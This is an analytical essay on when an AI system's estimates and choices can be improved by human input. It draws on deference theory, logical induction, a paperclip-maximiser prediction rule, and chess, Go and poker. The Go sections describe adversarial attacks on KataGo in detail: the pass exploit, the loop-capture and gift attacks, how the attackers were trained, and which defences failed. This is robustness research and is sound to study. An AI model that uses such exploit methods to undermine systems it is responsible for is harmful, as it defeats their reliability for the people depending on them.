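An efficient system is at least as accurate, by mean squared error, as the people it is compared with. If people who saw its estimate had more accurate ones, they could improve on it by using their own, which the definition of efficiency rules out. But the difference in accuracy can be arbitrarily small, so an efficient system may not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires performance that "greatly exceeds" that of humans.

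### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of when you should let an expert's opinions replace your own. The simplest rule, called Reflection, is that you should adopt the expert's probabilities when you learn them. For an estimate, this means E[X | a] = a, where the average is now taken over your own beliefs, which already account for what you know. Reflection is therefore much the same condition as epistemic efficiency, seen from one person's point of view.

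Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that this rule breaks down when experts are "modest", meaning that they are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose the best diagnostician in a hospital is either Ann or Bob. Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that she is the best, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance that Ann is. You know both figures but not which of them is the best. (The percentages come from one of the paper's examples.)

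You then learn that the best diagnostician gives Ann a 70% chance of being the best. Under Reflection, you should give her 70% too. But only Ann gives that figure, so you should be certain that she is the best. So nobody can follow Reflection while thinking that the expert might be modest.

A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Ann would then be certain too, so the contradiction disappears. But this rule also allows you to defer to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose that Ann and Bob each think there is an 80% chance that the other is the expert, while you think the chances are even. You satisfy New Reflection, because learning who the expert is would settle the matter for everyone. But if you follow the expert's actual opinion in a $1 bet at even odds on who the expert is, you will bet on the wrong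 person and are certain to lose $1, while tossing a coin would break even on average.

### Letting an expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would expect to do at least as well by using her probabilities as by using your own. They call this condition Value. The expert doesn't have to be sure of herself. If she will give the truth a probability of 80% or 90%, and you can do no better than 50%, you should let her choose.

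They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t.

In words, if you learned only that the expert's estimate was at least t, your estimate would also be at least t, and the same has to hold with "at most" in place of "at least". You don't have to match her exact figure.

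They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure, or equally accurate if the two never differ. A measure is reasonable if people always expect to score best by reporting their honest estimate. Mean squared error is one such measure.

One direction of this equivalence is easy to see. If you would let the expert make every decision for you, you would also let her choose which number to report when you will be paid for accuracy, because that choice is itself a decision. The other direction is surprising because it starts from accuracy alone and concludes that you would let her make every practical choice. It holds only if "accurate" covers every quantity and every reasonable measure of accuracy.

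One of the paper's counterexamples shows why a single measure isn't enough. Suppose you think a machine is sound with probability 80%, and has fault A or fault B with probability 10% each. If it has a fault, an engineer will know which one. If it is sound, she will give each fault a 20% chance. You expect her mean squared error on whether there is any fault to be 0.128, and yours to be 0.16. By this measure, you expect her to be more accurate than you about every quantity that depends on the machine's state.

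Now someone offers a bet that wins $7 if the machine is faulty and loses $3 if it is sound. The engineer will always accept, because her probability of a fault is never below 40%. By your probabilities, the bet loses 0.8 × $3 − 0.2 × $7 = $1 on average. You would rather decide for yourself, even though you expect her to have the better score. So the fact that a system is ahead on one measure of accuracy is not enough to justify letting it decide.

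Trusting an expert's answers to yes-or-no questions isn't enough either. In another counterexample, your probabilities for three outcomes are 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which one occurs. You trust the expert on every yes-or-no question about the outcomes, even after learning part of the answer. But she is sure to accept the bet, while you expect to lose 0.26 on it.

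These results link the two halves of Yudkowsky's definition by connecting better estimates with better choices. But Total Trust is weaker than efficiency. An example from Dorst and colleagues, retold here as a story about rain, illustrates this. Suppose you know only that it rains on half of all days. On a quarter of days a forecaster says 100%, and it always rains. On another quarter she says 0%, and it never rains. On the remaining half she says 60%, but it rains on only half of those days.

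You are better off letting her forecasts decide any bet on rain, because your alternative is to forecast 50% every day. That would give you a mean squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for her forecasts. You can still improve on them by treating 60% as 50%, which reduces the error to 0.125. She passes the test of Total Trust about rain, but she isn't efficient relative to you, because you can predict that her forecasts of 60% will be too high on average.

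Total Trust compares an expert's opinion with the one you held before hearing it, while efficiency compares a system's estimate with the opinion you can form afterwards by combining that estimate with what you know. An expert's opinion can easily be better than your original one and still be improved by what you know.

Another difference is that Value concerns how well an expert's probabilities serve your goals, whereas instrumental efficiency concerns how well an agent serves its own. You might rely on an AI system's probabilities for every decision you make and still not want it to make any of them, because its goals differed from yours.

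### Critics who have limited time to think

The equation for epistemic efficiency is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that people can work out everything that follows from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the same problem in ordinary probability theory, using the 87,653rd digit of π. If this digit is a 7, that fact follows from the definition of π, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly put the probability of a 7 at 10%.

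Let X be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. What humans know already settles X, so E[X − a | a, h] = 0 holds only if the system's estimate is exactly right. But nobody who has yet to do the calculation can tell whether 10% is too high or too low. Yudkowsky's definition concerns only errors that people can predict, so the equation should cover only corrections that people can find. Let g(a, h) be a rule for adjusting estimates, which is positive when the rule is to raise the estimate and negative when it is to lower it. The condition then becomes

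E[(X − a) · g(a, h)] = 0, for every rule g that people can work out and apply.

If this average were above zero for some rule, the rule would tend to raise estimates that were too low and lower those that were too high. A small enough adjustment in that direction would make the system more accurate.

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI built a theory of this kind for mathematical claims, with computer programs as the critics. Their reasoner publishes probabilities for these claims every day, while a slow process of proof adds to the list of known theorems. The probabilities also serve as prices. If the reasoner gives a claim 50%, the programs can buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents each, and each share pays $1 if the claim is true.

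A trader is a program that reads the history of prices each day and places orders. It exploits the reasoner if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day will spend a few dollars before the proof appears, then make 50 cents every day after that.

The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that the choice of limit isn't crucial. A stricter limit on the traders would allow a faster but less capable reasoner. Like the reference group in Yudkowsky's definition,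 the limit determines whose criticisms count.

The main theorem is that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The proof depends on finding prices at which a given trader would neither buy nor sell. The program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and publishes prices at which this combined trader has no worthwhile trade. Such prices are guaranteed to exist only if each trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there might be no price at which it would do neither.

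Many good properties follow from the criterion. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion will eventually assign nearly 100% probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish running the program to check.

The result closest to epistemic efficiency concerns bias. Let P1, P2 and so on be the probabilities that the reasoner gives to a series of claims, the first on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. Let T be 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. A critic gives each claim a weight w between 0 and 1, to pick out those on which he thinks the reasoner is biased. The average bias on the claims he picks is

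[w1(P1 − T1) + … + wn(Pn − Tn)] / (w1 + … + wn).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if this average converges as n grows, it converges to zero. The critic may use any polynomial-time method whose weights change smoothly with the published prices, as long as he keeps picking claims forever. For instance, he could concentrate on claims that the reasoner prices above 50%. The weights play the same role as the correction rule g.

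### What a guarantee about the limit leaves out

The logical induction criterion applies over an infinite future and sets no limit on how long the reasoner may take to improve. A reasoner could publish absurd prices for its first billion days and still satisfy the criterion, because traders would make only a finite amount in that period and exploitation requires gains without limit. A finite record therefore can't refute the claim that a system satisfies the criterion. Even if the claim is true, a user can't use it to judge how far to trust tomorrow's estimate.

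The average bias also doesn't have to settle. Suppose the claims come in longer and longer runs, all true or all false, and nobody can predict the next run, so 50% is the sensible probability for each claim. After a run of a billion true claims, the reasoner's estimates will look far too low on average, and after a later, longer run of false claims they will look far too high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if the reasoner can find out whether earlier claims were true before it has to assign a probability to the next one.

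They also acknowledge that their program wastes computing power and doesn't select which questions to work on, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". For Yudkowsky's purposes, it is useful as a proof of consistency, because it shows that an imperfect reasoner with limited computing power can, in the long run, make estimates in which a whole class of critics can detect no bias. Human experts are a different class of critics. They have their own evidence about the world, and they want to judge estimates made this year rather than in the long run.

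### The rule for choices

For choices, the definition becomes an inequality. Let x be the strategy that an agent chooses, y any strategy that humans can think of, and U the agent's utility function. Instrumental efficiency requires

E[U(x) − U(y) | x, h] ≥ 0, for every such y.

The agent may do much better than the best human suggestion, but it may not do worse on average.

An agent with good enough estimates will satisfy this inequality. Suppose it estimates the utility of every strategy on a list and picks the highest, and people can't improve any of these estimates even after seeing all of them. Someone who still prefers another strategy on the list must think the agent has overrated its choice or underrated the alternative, and by assumption she has no good grounds for either view. The argument fails if she has thought of a strategy that isn't on the list, so Yudkowsky requires the agent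 to search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans can.

Good choices don't require good estimates. An agent that overrates every strategy by the same amount will still choose the best one, although anyone who knows about this bias can predict that the results will fall short of its estimates.

Yudkowsky's rule on Arbital for judging predictions is based on this inequality. Under the rule, a paperclip maximiser will not do X if a human can think of a plan Y that seems better, unless Y has an unexpected flaw or X works better than expected.

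Yudkowsky recommends the short answer that the AI wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. Listing the exceptions every time would give the original prediction more attention than it deserves.

The surer you are that Y is better than X, the more the rule weakens a prediction that the AI will choose X. An AI that rates Y above X will not choose X, so if you are 90% sure that the AI would still rate Y higher after studying both, you can give X at most a 10% chance. If Y is a rough idea whose yield you can barely estimate, the prediction may still be reasonable.

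The rule also sets a minimum, but no maximum, for what people should expect the AI to achieve. If they expect the best plan they can find to yield two billion paperclips, they should expect at least two billion from the AI, whatever plan it uses.

A bad result doesn't show that the AI broke the rule, since the comparison is between expected utilities. A family that insures its house against fire will usually end up poorer than if it hadn't, but that doesn't make the insurance a mistake.

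### What the rule assumes about goals and options

If the AI does X after all, another possible explanation is that you were wrong about its goal. Perhaps it values human survival as well as paperclips. Yudkowsky's example avoids this problem by stipulating that the AI values only paperclips.

The rule also assumes that the agent could carry out Y. A chess program can only make legal moves, so it can't win by distracting its opponent, even if that might work well. Similarly, if a company's scheduling program can only assign the lorries the company has, the fact that the company should have bought another doesn't count against the program.

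Giving the AI the same options as a human is not enough to test its reasoning if the human has private information. Suppose a safe contains a large stock of wire, and you know the four-digit combination but the AI doesn't. The AI could enter any combination, including the right one, so your plan is among its options. You can choose a better plan than the AI can, but only because you know the combination. As with estimates, anyone testing the AI's reasoning should first tell it what you know.

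### The time-machine metaphor

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a device connected to an output channel. For every possible output, the device looks into the future and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no thoughts or intentions. The metaphor is an alternative to imagining a human mind inside the machine that people could flatter, bore or persuade, which leads to many bad predictions about AI.

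Someone who pictures the paperclip maximiser as a mind may think up arguments to convince it that trading with people is worthwhile. The time machine has no mind to convince, so the only question is whether a future with trade really contains more paperclips than every other future the machine could bring about.

An efficient agent's choices are unbiased, in the statistical sense, as far as people can tell. In the entry's example, an observer might notice that a chess program from 1985 moves its queen more often than winning requires, but an ordinary player without a computer could find no such habit in a program from 2015.

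The metaphor exaggerates what an efficient agent can do, as the entry acknowledges. A time machine could open a file protected by a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key worked. A superintelligence might have no way of finding the key, but it would still be efficient relative to people who couldn't find it either.

The time machine metaphor can mislead because a time machine has nothing to learn from anyone. An AI that didn't know the combination to the safe would change its plans if you told it, and the new plans might well be better. The metaphor gives good reason to doubt that charm or pleading will work on an efficient agent, but it is a poor guide to whether new evidence will.

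### Must a superintelligence be efficient?

The self-correction argument for this, from the comments on Arbital, assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows of and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors.

Suppose the system has removed every error it can foresee, so it predicts that its remaining error, X − a, is zero. If it is at least as good as humans at predicting this error, then zero must be at least as accurate as any prediction that people can make from a and h. If accuracy is measured by mean squared error and people make the best use of what they know, this is true exactly when E[X − a | a, h] = 0, which is the equation for epistemic efficiency. So for a system that has removed its known biases, assuming that it predicts its own remaining errors at least as well as humans do is equivalent to assuming that it is efficient.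 The argument is valid, but anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt that assumption.

Greater general ability doesn't make up for missing information. The valuation program without access to the inside of the house estimates prices far better than the visitor does. Its estimates have no bias detectable from its own data, so it cannot predict its remaining errors, but the visitor can predict them perfectly.

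The assumption that an AI will correct every bias it knows of can also fail when an estimate changes what it is estimating. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A price of 49 cents is too low because it makes the sentence true, but raising the price to 50 cents makes the sentence false, so that price is too high.

Something similar could happen to a traffic app that publishes the chance of a jam on a bridge. If drivers avoid the bridge whenever the figure is 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise, anyone who sees the figure can tell whether it is too high or too low. Greater intelligence would not help the app find a better figure. If drivers' behavior instead changed gradually as the figure rose, some figure would turn out to be right.

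Yudkowsky's own argument is that the system would already have made any correction a person could think of. This is less circular because it doesn't build efficiency into the meaning of "superintelligence". It does assume that the system has the person's information and can follow her reasoning, and someone can check both assumptions in a particular case by giving the system her evidence and method.

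The system must also recognise that her correction is right. If a thousand critics propose different corrections, the system must be able to tell which are right as well as understand them all, and for most questions this requires a record of how each critic's earlier corrections turned out. The program of Garrabrant and colleagues solves this problem for mathematical claims by simulating the critics as traders and setting its prices so that none of them can go on profiting from the same error forever. It has to simulate more critics every day, and it may not finish learning from them in any length of time its users could wait.

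## Chess, Go and poker as test cases

Games avoid most of the difficulties of testing instrumental efficiency. The rules fix the goal, both players choose from the same kinds of legal move, and in chess and Go both see the whole board, so a critic has no information that the program lacks. If she thinks another move is better than the program's, she can play the position out many times from each move and compare the results.

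Humans rarely play well enough to settle a close question by playing out the position, so critics usually ask another engine (a game-playing program), or the same engine with more time. If engines misjudge a whole class of positions, the engine used for this check will make the same mistake as the one being checked. Chess endings with seven or fewer pieces are an exception, because programmers have computed the correct result of every such position.

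### Two criteria for chess

Yudkowsky has given different answers on whether chess engines are efficient. On his ladder of ability levels, a program is efficient when human advice no longer improves its play, and he places chess at about that level in 2016. In his Arbital entry on efficiency, he instead uses the standard that every move that looks like a mistake to humans must be secretly clever. He writes that modern engines don't yet meet this standard, because we don't dismiss out of hand the idea that a human has found a better move. A reply to that entry suggests, by contrast, that an AI that wasn't efficient at chess couldn't play at a superhuman level.

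The two criteria can give different results for the same games. Suppose a grandmaster reviews 1,000 of an engine's moves and objects to 50 of them. She is right about five and wrong about 45, and all the mistakes are equally serious. Replacing the engine's move every time she objects would make its play worse, so the engine meets the first criterion. But five moves that looked like mistakes to her were mistakes, so it fails the second.

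Now suppose that all five were in one recognisable kind of position. The grandmaster could overrule the engine only in positions of that kind. Her advice would then improve the engine's play, and the engine would fail the first criterion too. A fair test of whether humans add value therefore has to let them choose when to intervene. A tournament in which humans overrule engines too often may show no benefit from human help, even though a more disciplined adviser could improve the engine's play.

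Applied this way, the first criterion is closer to Yudkowsky's general definition of efficiency, which covers only systematic errors, and the second is closer to his stricter wording for strategies. The conflict makes no difference for most people. Yudkowsky writes that anyone short of an international grandmaster with hours to think should treat a modern engine as efficient relative to them. One commenter contrasts this with Google Maps, saying that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are.

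### Human–engine teams

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, tried out human–engine teams in 1998 by playing a match against Veselin Topalov in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the assisted match ended 3–3. The engines evidently helped Topalov, but because both players had one, the match didn't test whether a player and an engine together were stronger than the engine alone.

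Freestyle chess tournaments could show whether people still added anything to engines' play, because they admitted humans, engines and any combination of the two. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes one held online in 2005, in which teams of humans and machines beat even the strongest computers. The winners were two American amateurs using three ordinary computers. Kasparov says their skill at directing the engines' analysis outweighed the greater chess knowledge of the grandmasters they faced. People could therefore still add something in 2005, years after engines had begun to beat world champions.

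The advantage then shrank. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that human–engine teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle event and engines alone won 42. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each took part and what hardware they used. By about 2016, according to Yudkowsky's ladder, teams were starting to lose out to engines alone.

A more exact date would be hard to establish, because strong engines draw most of their games against each other. Suppose a human adviser helps an engine win 3% of its games against an identical engine, lose 2% and draw the other 95%. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the team averages 0.505 points a game, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. It would take roughly 1,300 games for an advantage this small to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a tournament can easily be too short to reveal a small human contribution.

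Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute. Players have days for each move and may consult engines, so the leading competitors are in effect human–engine teams. In recent world championship finals, well over 80% of games have ended in draws.

This high draw rate has two possible explanations. People may no longer find improvements on the engines' moves, or they may still find them but draw anyway because the opposing engine defends well enough. The second case also counts as efficiency by Yudkowsky's definition, because only the result of the game matters here. The occasional decisive game may reflect either one player's insight or the other's weaker computer.

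### Fortresses

If human advice still helps anywhere in chess, fortresses are a likely place to look. A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down despite having more material. For example, a bishop and a pawn normally win against a bare king. But if White's pawn is on the edge of the board, the black king reaches the corner where the pawn would become a queen, and the bishop cannot attack that corner because it moves on squares of the other colour, White can never drive the king out.

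A person can see this by reasoning about the whole plan. The bishop never attacks the corner, so nothing will change. An engine without special knowledge of the ending searches many moves ahead and counts the pieces. White still has more material at every depth, so the engine keeps reporting an advantage that doesn't exist.

In 2017, the Penrose Institute publicised a more elaborate example, in which Black had an overwhelming lead in pieces, including three bishops that all moved on dark squares. Engines of the time rated the position as winning for Black, but people could see that White would draw by keeping the king on light squares.

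Some newer programs have solved fortress positions. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a group of AlphaZero programs (chess players that learn from games against themselves) to play in varied styles. The group solved twice as many hard puzzles as a single AlphaZero, including Penrose-type positions. Engines have kept improving since, so a claim that they misjudge a fortress may be out of date and should first be checked on a current engine.

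An engine that misjudges a fortress makes an epistemic error, because a person who recognises the fortress can predict that the engine's evaluation is too high. The error is also instrumental only if it leads the engine to choose a worse move, which can't happen if the position is a draw whatever the engine plays. Suppose the engine can either win slowly or capture a rook but let the opponent set up a fortress. If it takes the rook, a human who saw the fortress had a better strategy.

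### KataGo in ordinary play

Go gives much stronger evidence that a superhuman program can make mistakes people can see. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is stronger than any human player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, called beating AI on even terms "currently impossible" before he played KataGo in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). He started with a handicap of two extra stones on the board and won two of the three games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. Shin said afterwards that he still wasn't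 confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two.

Forecasts of that match also show that an estimate of a player's chances depends on the opponent it assumes. An AI evaluation of the handicap gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports that he had put his own chances against KataGo at about 10% before the match. Programs like KataGo learn to evaluate positions from games between equals, and against an equal a two-stone lead is close to decisive. Anyone who knew that a human would be playing one side could predict that 99% was too high. In the first game, Shin's estimated chances also passed 99% before a mistake in one corner lost him the game.

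### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, looking for weaknesses that never appear in ordinary games.

Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves. Here the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed any position into that network but couldn't see its weights. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

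A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule. It left a few stones inside territory that KataGo had nearly secured. KataGo passed too early, and under the scoring rules used, those stones cancelled its points there. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

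They repeated the training against this repaired version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a long chain of stones that forms a closed loop. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which the attacker began using apparently dead stones at move 74 and took more than 100 further moves to surround the loop. KataGo didn't respond in time and lost the whole chain.

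Search helped KataGo only a little. Go researchers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

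The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The attacker wins by exploiting one mistake that KataGo makes and people don't.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A spectator who recognised the loop would have known that this figure was far too high. KataGo is therefore neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to humans in these positions.

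David Wu, who created KataGo, attributes the error to the loop. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he points out that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large loop. In many of the misjudged positions, breaking the loop without changing the rest of the fight removes the error. Such loops are rare in normal games, so a program trained on its own games has few chances to learn about them.

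### A human repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same plan without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

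Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win a match against KataGo, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still win. They faced different versions, years apart, but most of the difference comes from strategy. Shin tried to play better Go than a handicapped KataGo, whereas Pelrine steered it into the one kind of position where it plays worse than a beginner.

Pelrine succeeded with a strategy that a machine had found. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts had studied it closely. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used these weaknesses before they trained an attacker to look for them. KataGo may well have looked efficient relative to unaided humans in 2021. After the attacker found the strategy, an expert could learn it from game records and use it without a machine present. A reference group's tools therefore include what its members have already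 learned from other machines, as well as what they may consult during the game.

How much people can add to KataGo's play also depends on its opponents. If dangerous loops appear in one ordinary game in 10,000, an adviser who spots them and saves every such game raises KataGo's winning rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Against an attacker that wins 97% of the time, the same advice could raise it from 3% to nearly 100%. "Go" is therefore too broad a description of the domain, because KataGo may be very nearly efficient against ordinary opponents but far from efficient when the opponent could be anyone.

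### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games in training started from positions in which the loop attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of their standards, that a Go program should not make mistakes humans can easily correct, is close to instrumental efficiency. They also asked how much computing power a new attacker would need.

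They began with later versions of KataGo, which had seen many more loop positions in training. New attackers beat these too, one of them with a different trick called the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead comes back to life.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had played. They then trained a new attacker, which had played none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. The new attacker also found a loop attack.

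The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of points, which might explain why it misjudges a loop that stretches across half the board. Tseng and colleagues built a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost games involving such loops.

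| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions, to December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| More practice, to May 2024 | New loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
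| Transformer network | Adapted loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary, and the others from Tseng and colleagues. The defences made attacks harder. Attackers generally needed more training than before, and the fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment almost stopped winning when its opponent searched more deeply. But every defended program could still be beaten, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand.

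A newer design, from Ju, Wu and colleagues' *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), mixes the two types of network by alternating layers that read small neighbourhoods with layers that read the whole board. In 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the original attack's success rate fell from 70.44% with a conventional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. Both networks had learned from a million human games, so the comparison isolates the effect of the design fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about programs that learn from playing themselves. The test also used an old attack, and the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested had resisted old attacks but were vulnerable to a newly trained one.

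Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but their result doesn't depend on KataGo alone. A separate team led by Finbarr Timbers trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, and the attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues judge AlphaZero at that level to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

### Poker and the most an opponent could win

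The Go attackers can prove that a program has a weakness, but their failure to find one proves little. For some games, researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how much better than the minimax value an opponent does by knowing the strategy and making the best reply to it. The minimax value is the average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, the minimax value is zero. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining $0.25 a round on average. No other reply does better, so the strategy's exploitability is $0.25. If the player instead chose each option a third of the time, every reply would break even and the exploitability would be zero.

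Go has around 10^172 possible positions, far too many to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. An attacker's winnings give only a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more. But two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is small enough for an exact calculation. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for the game and calculated its exploitability.

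The program played against itself. After each round, it calculated how much better each alternative to each decision would have done, which game theorists call regret. It then chose the alternatives with the most accumulated regret more often. Over many rounds, its strategy approached one that no opponent could beat on average.

They stopped when the strategy's exploitability was just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). They argued that this was small enough to call the game "essentially" solved, because a person could not reliably detect the remaining error in a lifetime of play.

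Their imagined opponent plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so it moves the lifetime average by about 5 ÷ √61,000,000 = 0.00064 big blinds a hand. An observer would want a positive average to exceed about 1.64 times this figure, or 0.00105, to be 95% sure it was not luck. The perfect opponent expects to win about 0.00099 a hand, slightly less than this threshold.

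Of the results in the three games, this comes closest to demonstrating instrumental efficiency. It covers every possible opponent, and therefore every present and future human critic. It also quantifies the remaining error. An observer who examined the strategy directly could still find improvements, but they would be too small for anyone to notice from the results.

Programs for larger forms of poker have been easier to exploit. Viliam Lisý and Bowling (2017) used search to find lower bounds on the exploitability of leading programs for no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, and found that the programs were far from unbeatable. Like KataGo, they had done well against their usual opponents despite large, undetected weaknesses.

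### Safe play and the best play

Low exploitability guarantees efficiency only if the goal is to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each will break even against a child who always plays rock. Anyone watching could suggest playing paper as a better strategy. If the goal is to win as much as possible from this child, the unbeatable strategy isn't efficient. The same goes for the poker program when it faces an opponent who folds too often.

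Shin saw something similar in KataGo. After the match he said its weakness was being "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks even when behind. Every move loses against an opponent who has a two-stone lead and never errs, but a human may go wrong in a complicated fight, so starting one may be the best chance of winning even if it is unsound in theory.

If Shin is right, a human adviser who knows no more about Go than KataGo, but more about people, could improve its results in handicap games by telling it to start such a fight. His impression comes from three games and his preparation for them, so it needs to be tested by having KataGo play many handicap games with and without such advice.

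### Where rules and scores run out

A company deciding whether to build a factory has no score that defines success. It may want profit this year, survival for twenty years, or a good name in the town. Its options aren't fixed, since somebody may suggest renting, buying a rival or leaving the business. It will also make the decision only once, so if the factory fails, nobody can go back and test a critic's plan to find out whether it was better or the company was unlucky.

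Advice that helps in only one chess game in 10,000 is hard to detect, even though engines can play thousands of games overnight. In business or diplomacy, there may never be enough recorded cases for anyone to detect advice that helps so rarely.

Tseng and colleagues argue that if nobody could make a Go program reliable, making programs reliable at open-ended tasks will probably be harder. Go has an exact goal, an attacker may only place stones or pass, and the program is far ahead of humans on average. Their argument is persuasive for tasks with a determined opponent, such as computer security. It applies less directly to estimating the hydrogen in a star, because no opponent is searching for cases that the estimator gets wrong.

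KataGo is also a poor stand-in for the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's argument, which he expects to follow any reasoning that a human could use against it. A beginner will watch for the loop attack once a teacher explains it, whereas KataGo cannot understand an explanation and does not learn from its losses until its developers retrain it on more examples. Those losses show that a large lead over humans does not guarantee efficiency, but a system that could understand the explanation might stop falling for the attack after one loss.

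## Experiments on whether people add anything to an algorithm's judgment

A chess player can go back to a position and try her own move instead of the engine's, but a doctor can't both admit a patient and send him home to compare the results. Outside games, researchers therefore collect many past cases, each with an algorithm's output, a person's judgment and the outcome. Among cases with the same output, they check whether the person's judgment still helps predict the outcome. If it does, somebody could use it to correct the algorithm, so the algorithm is not epistemically efficient relative to that person (in the earlier notation, E[X | a, h] differs from a). A person can pass this test while being much less accurate than the algorithm, as the visitor in the house-valuation example would.

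### The broken leg

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the doctor should ignore its prediction.

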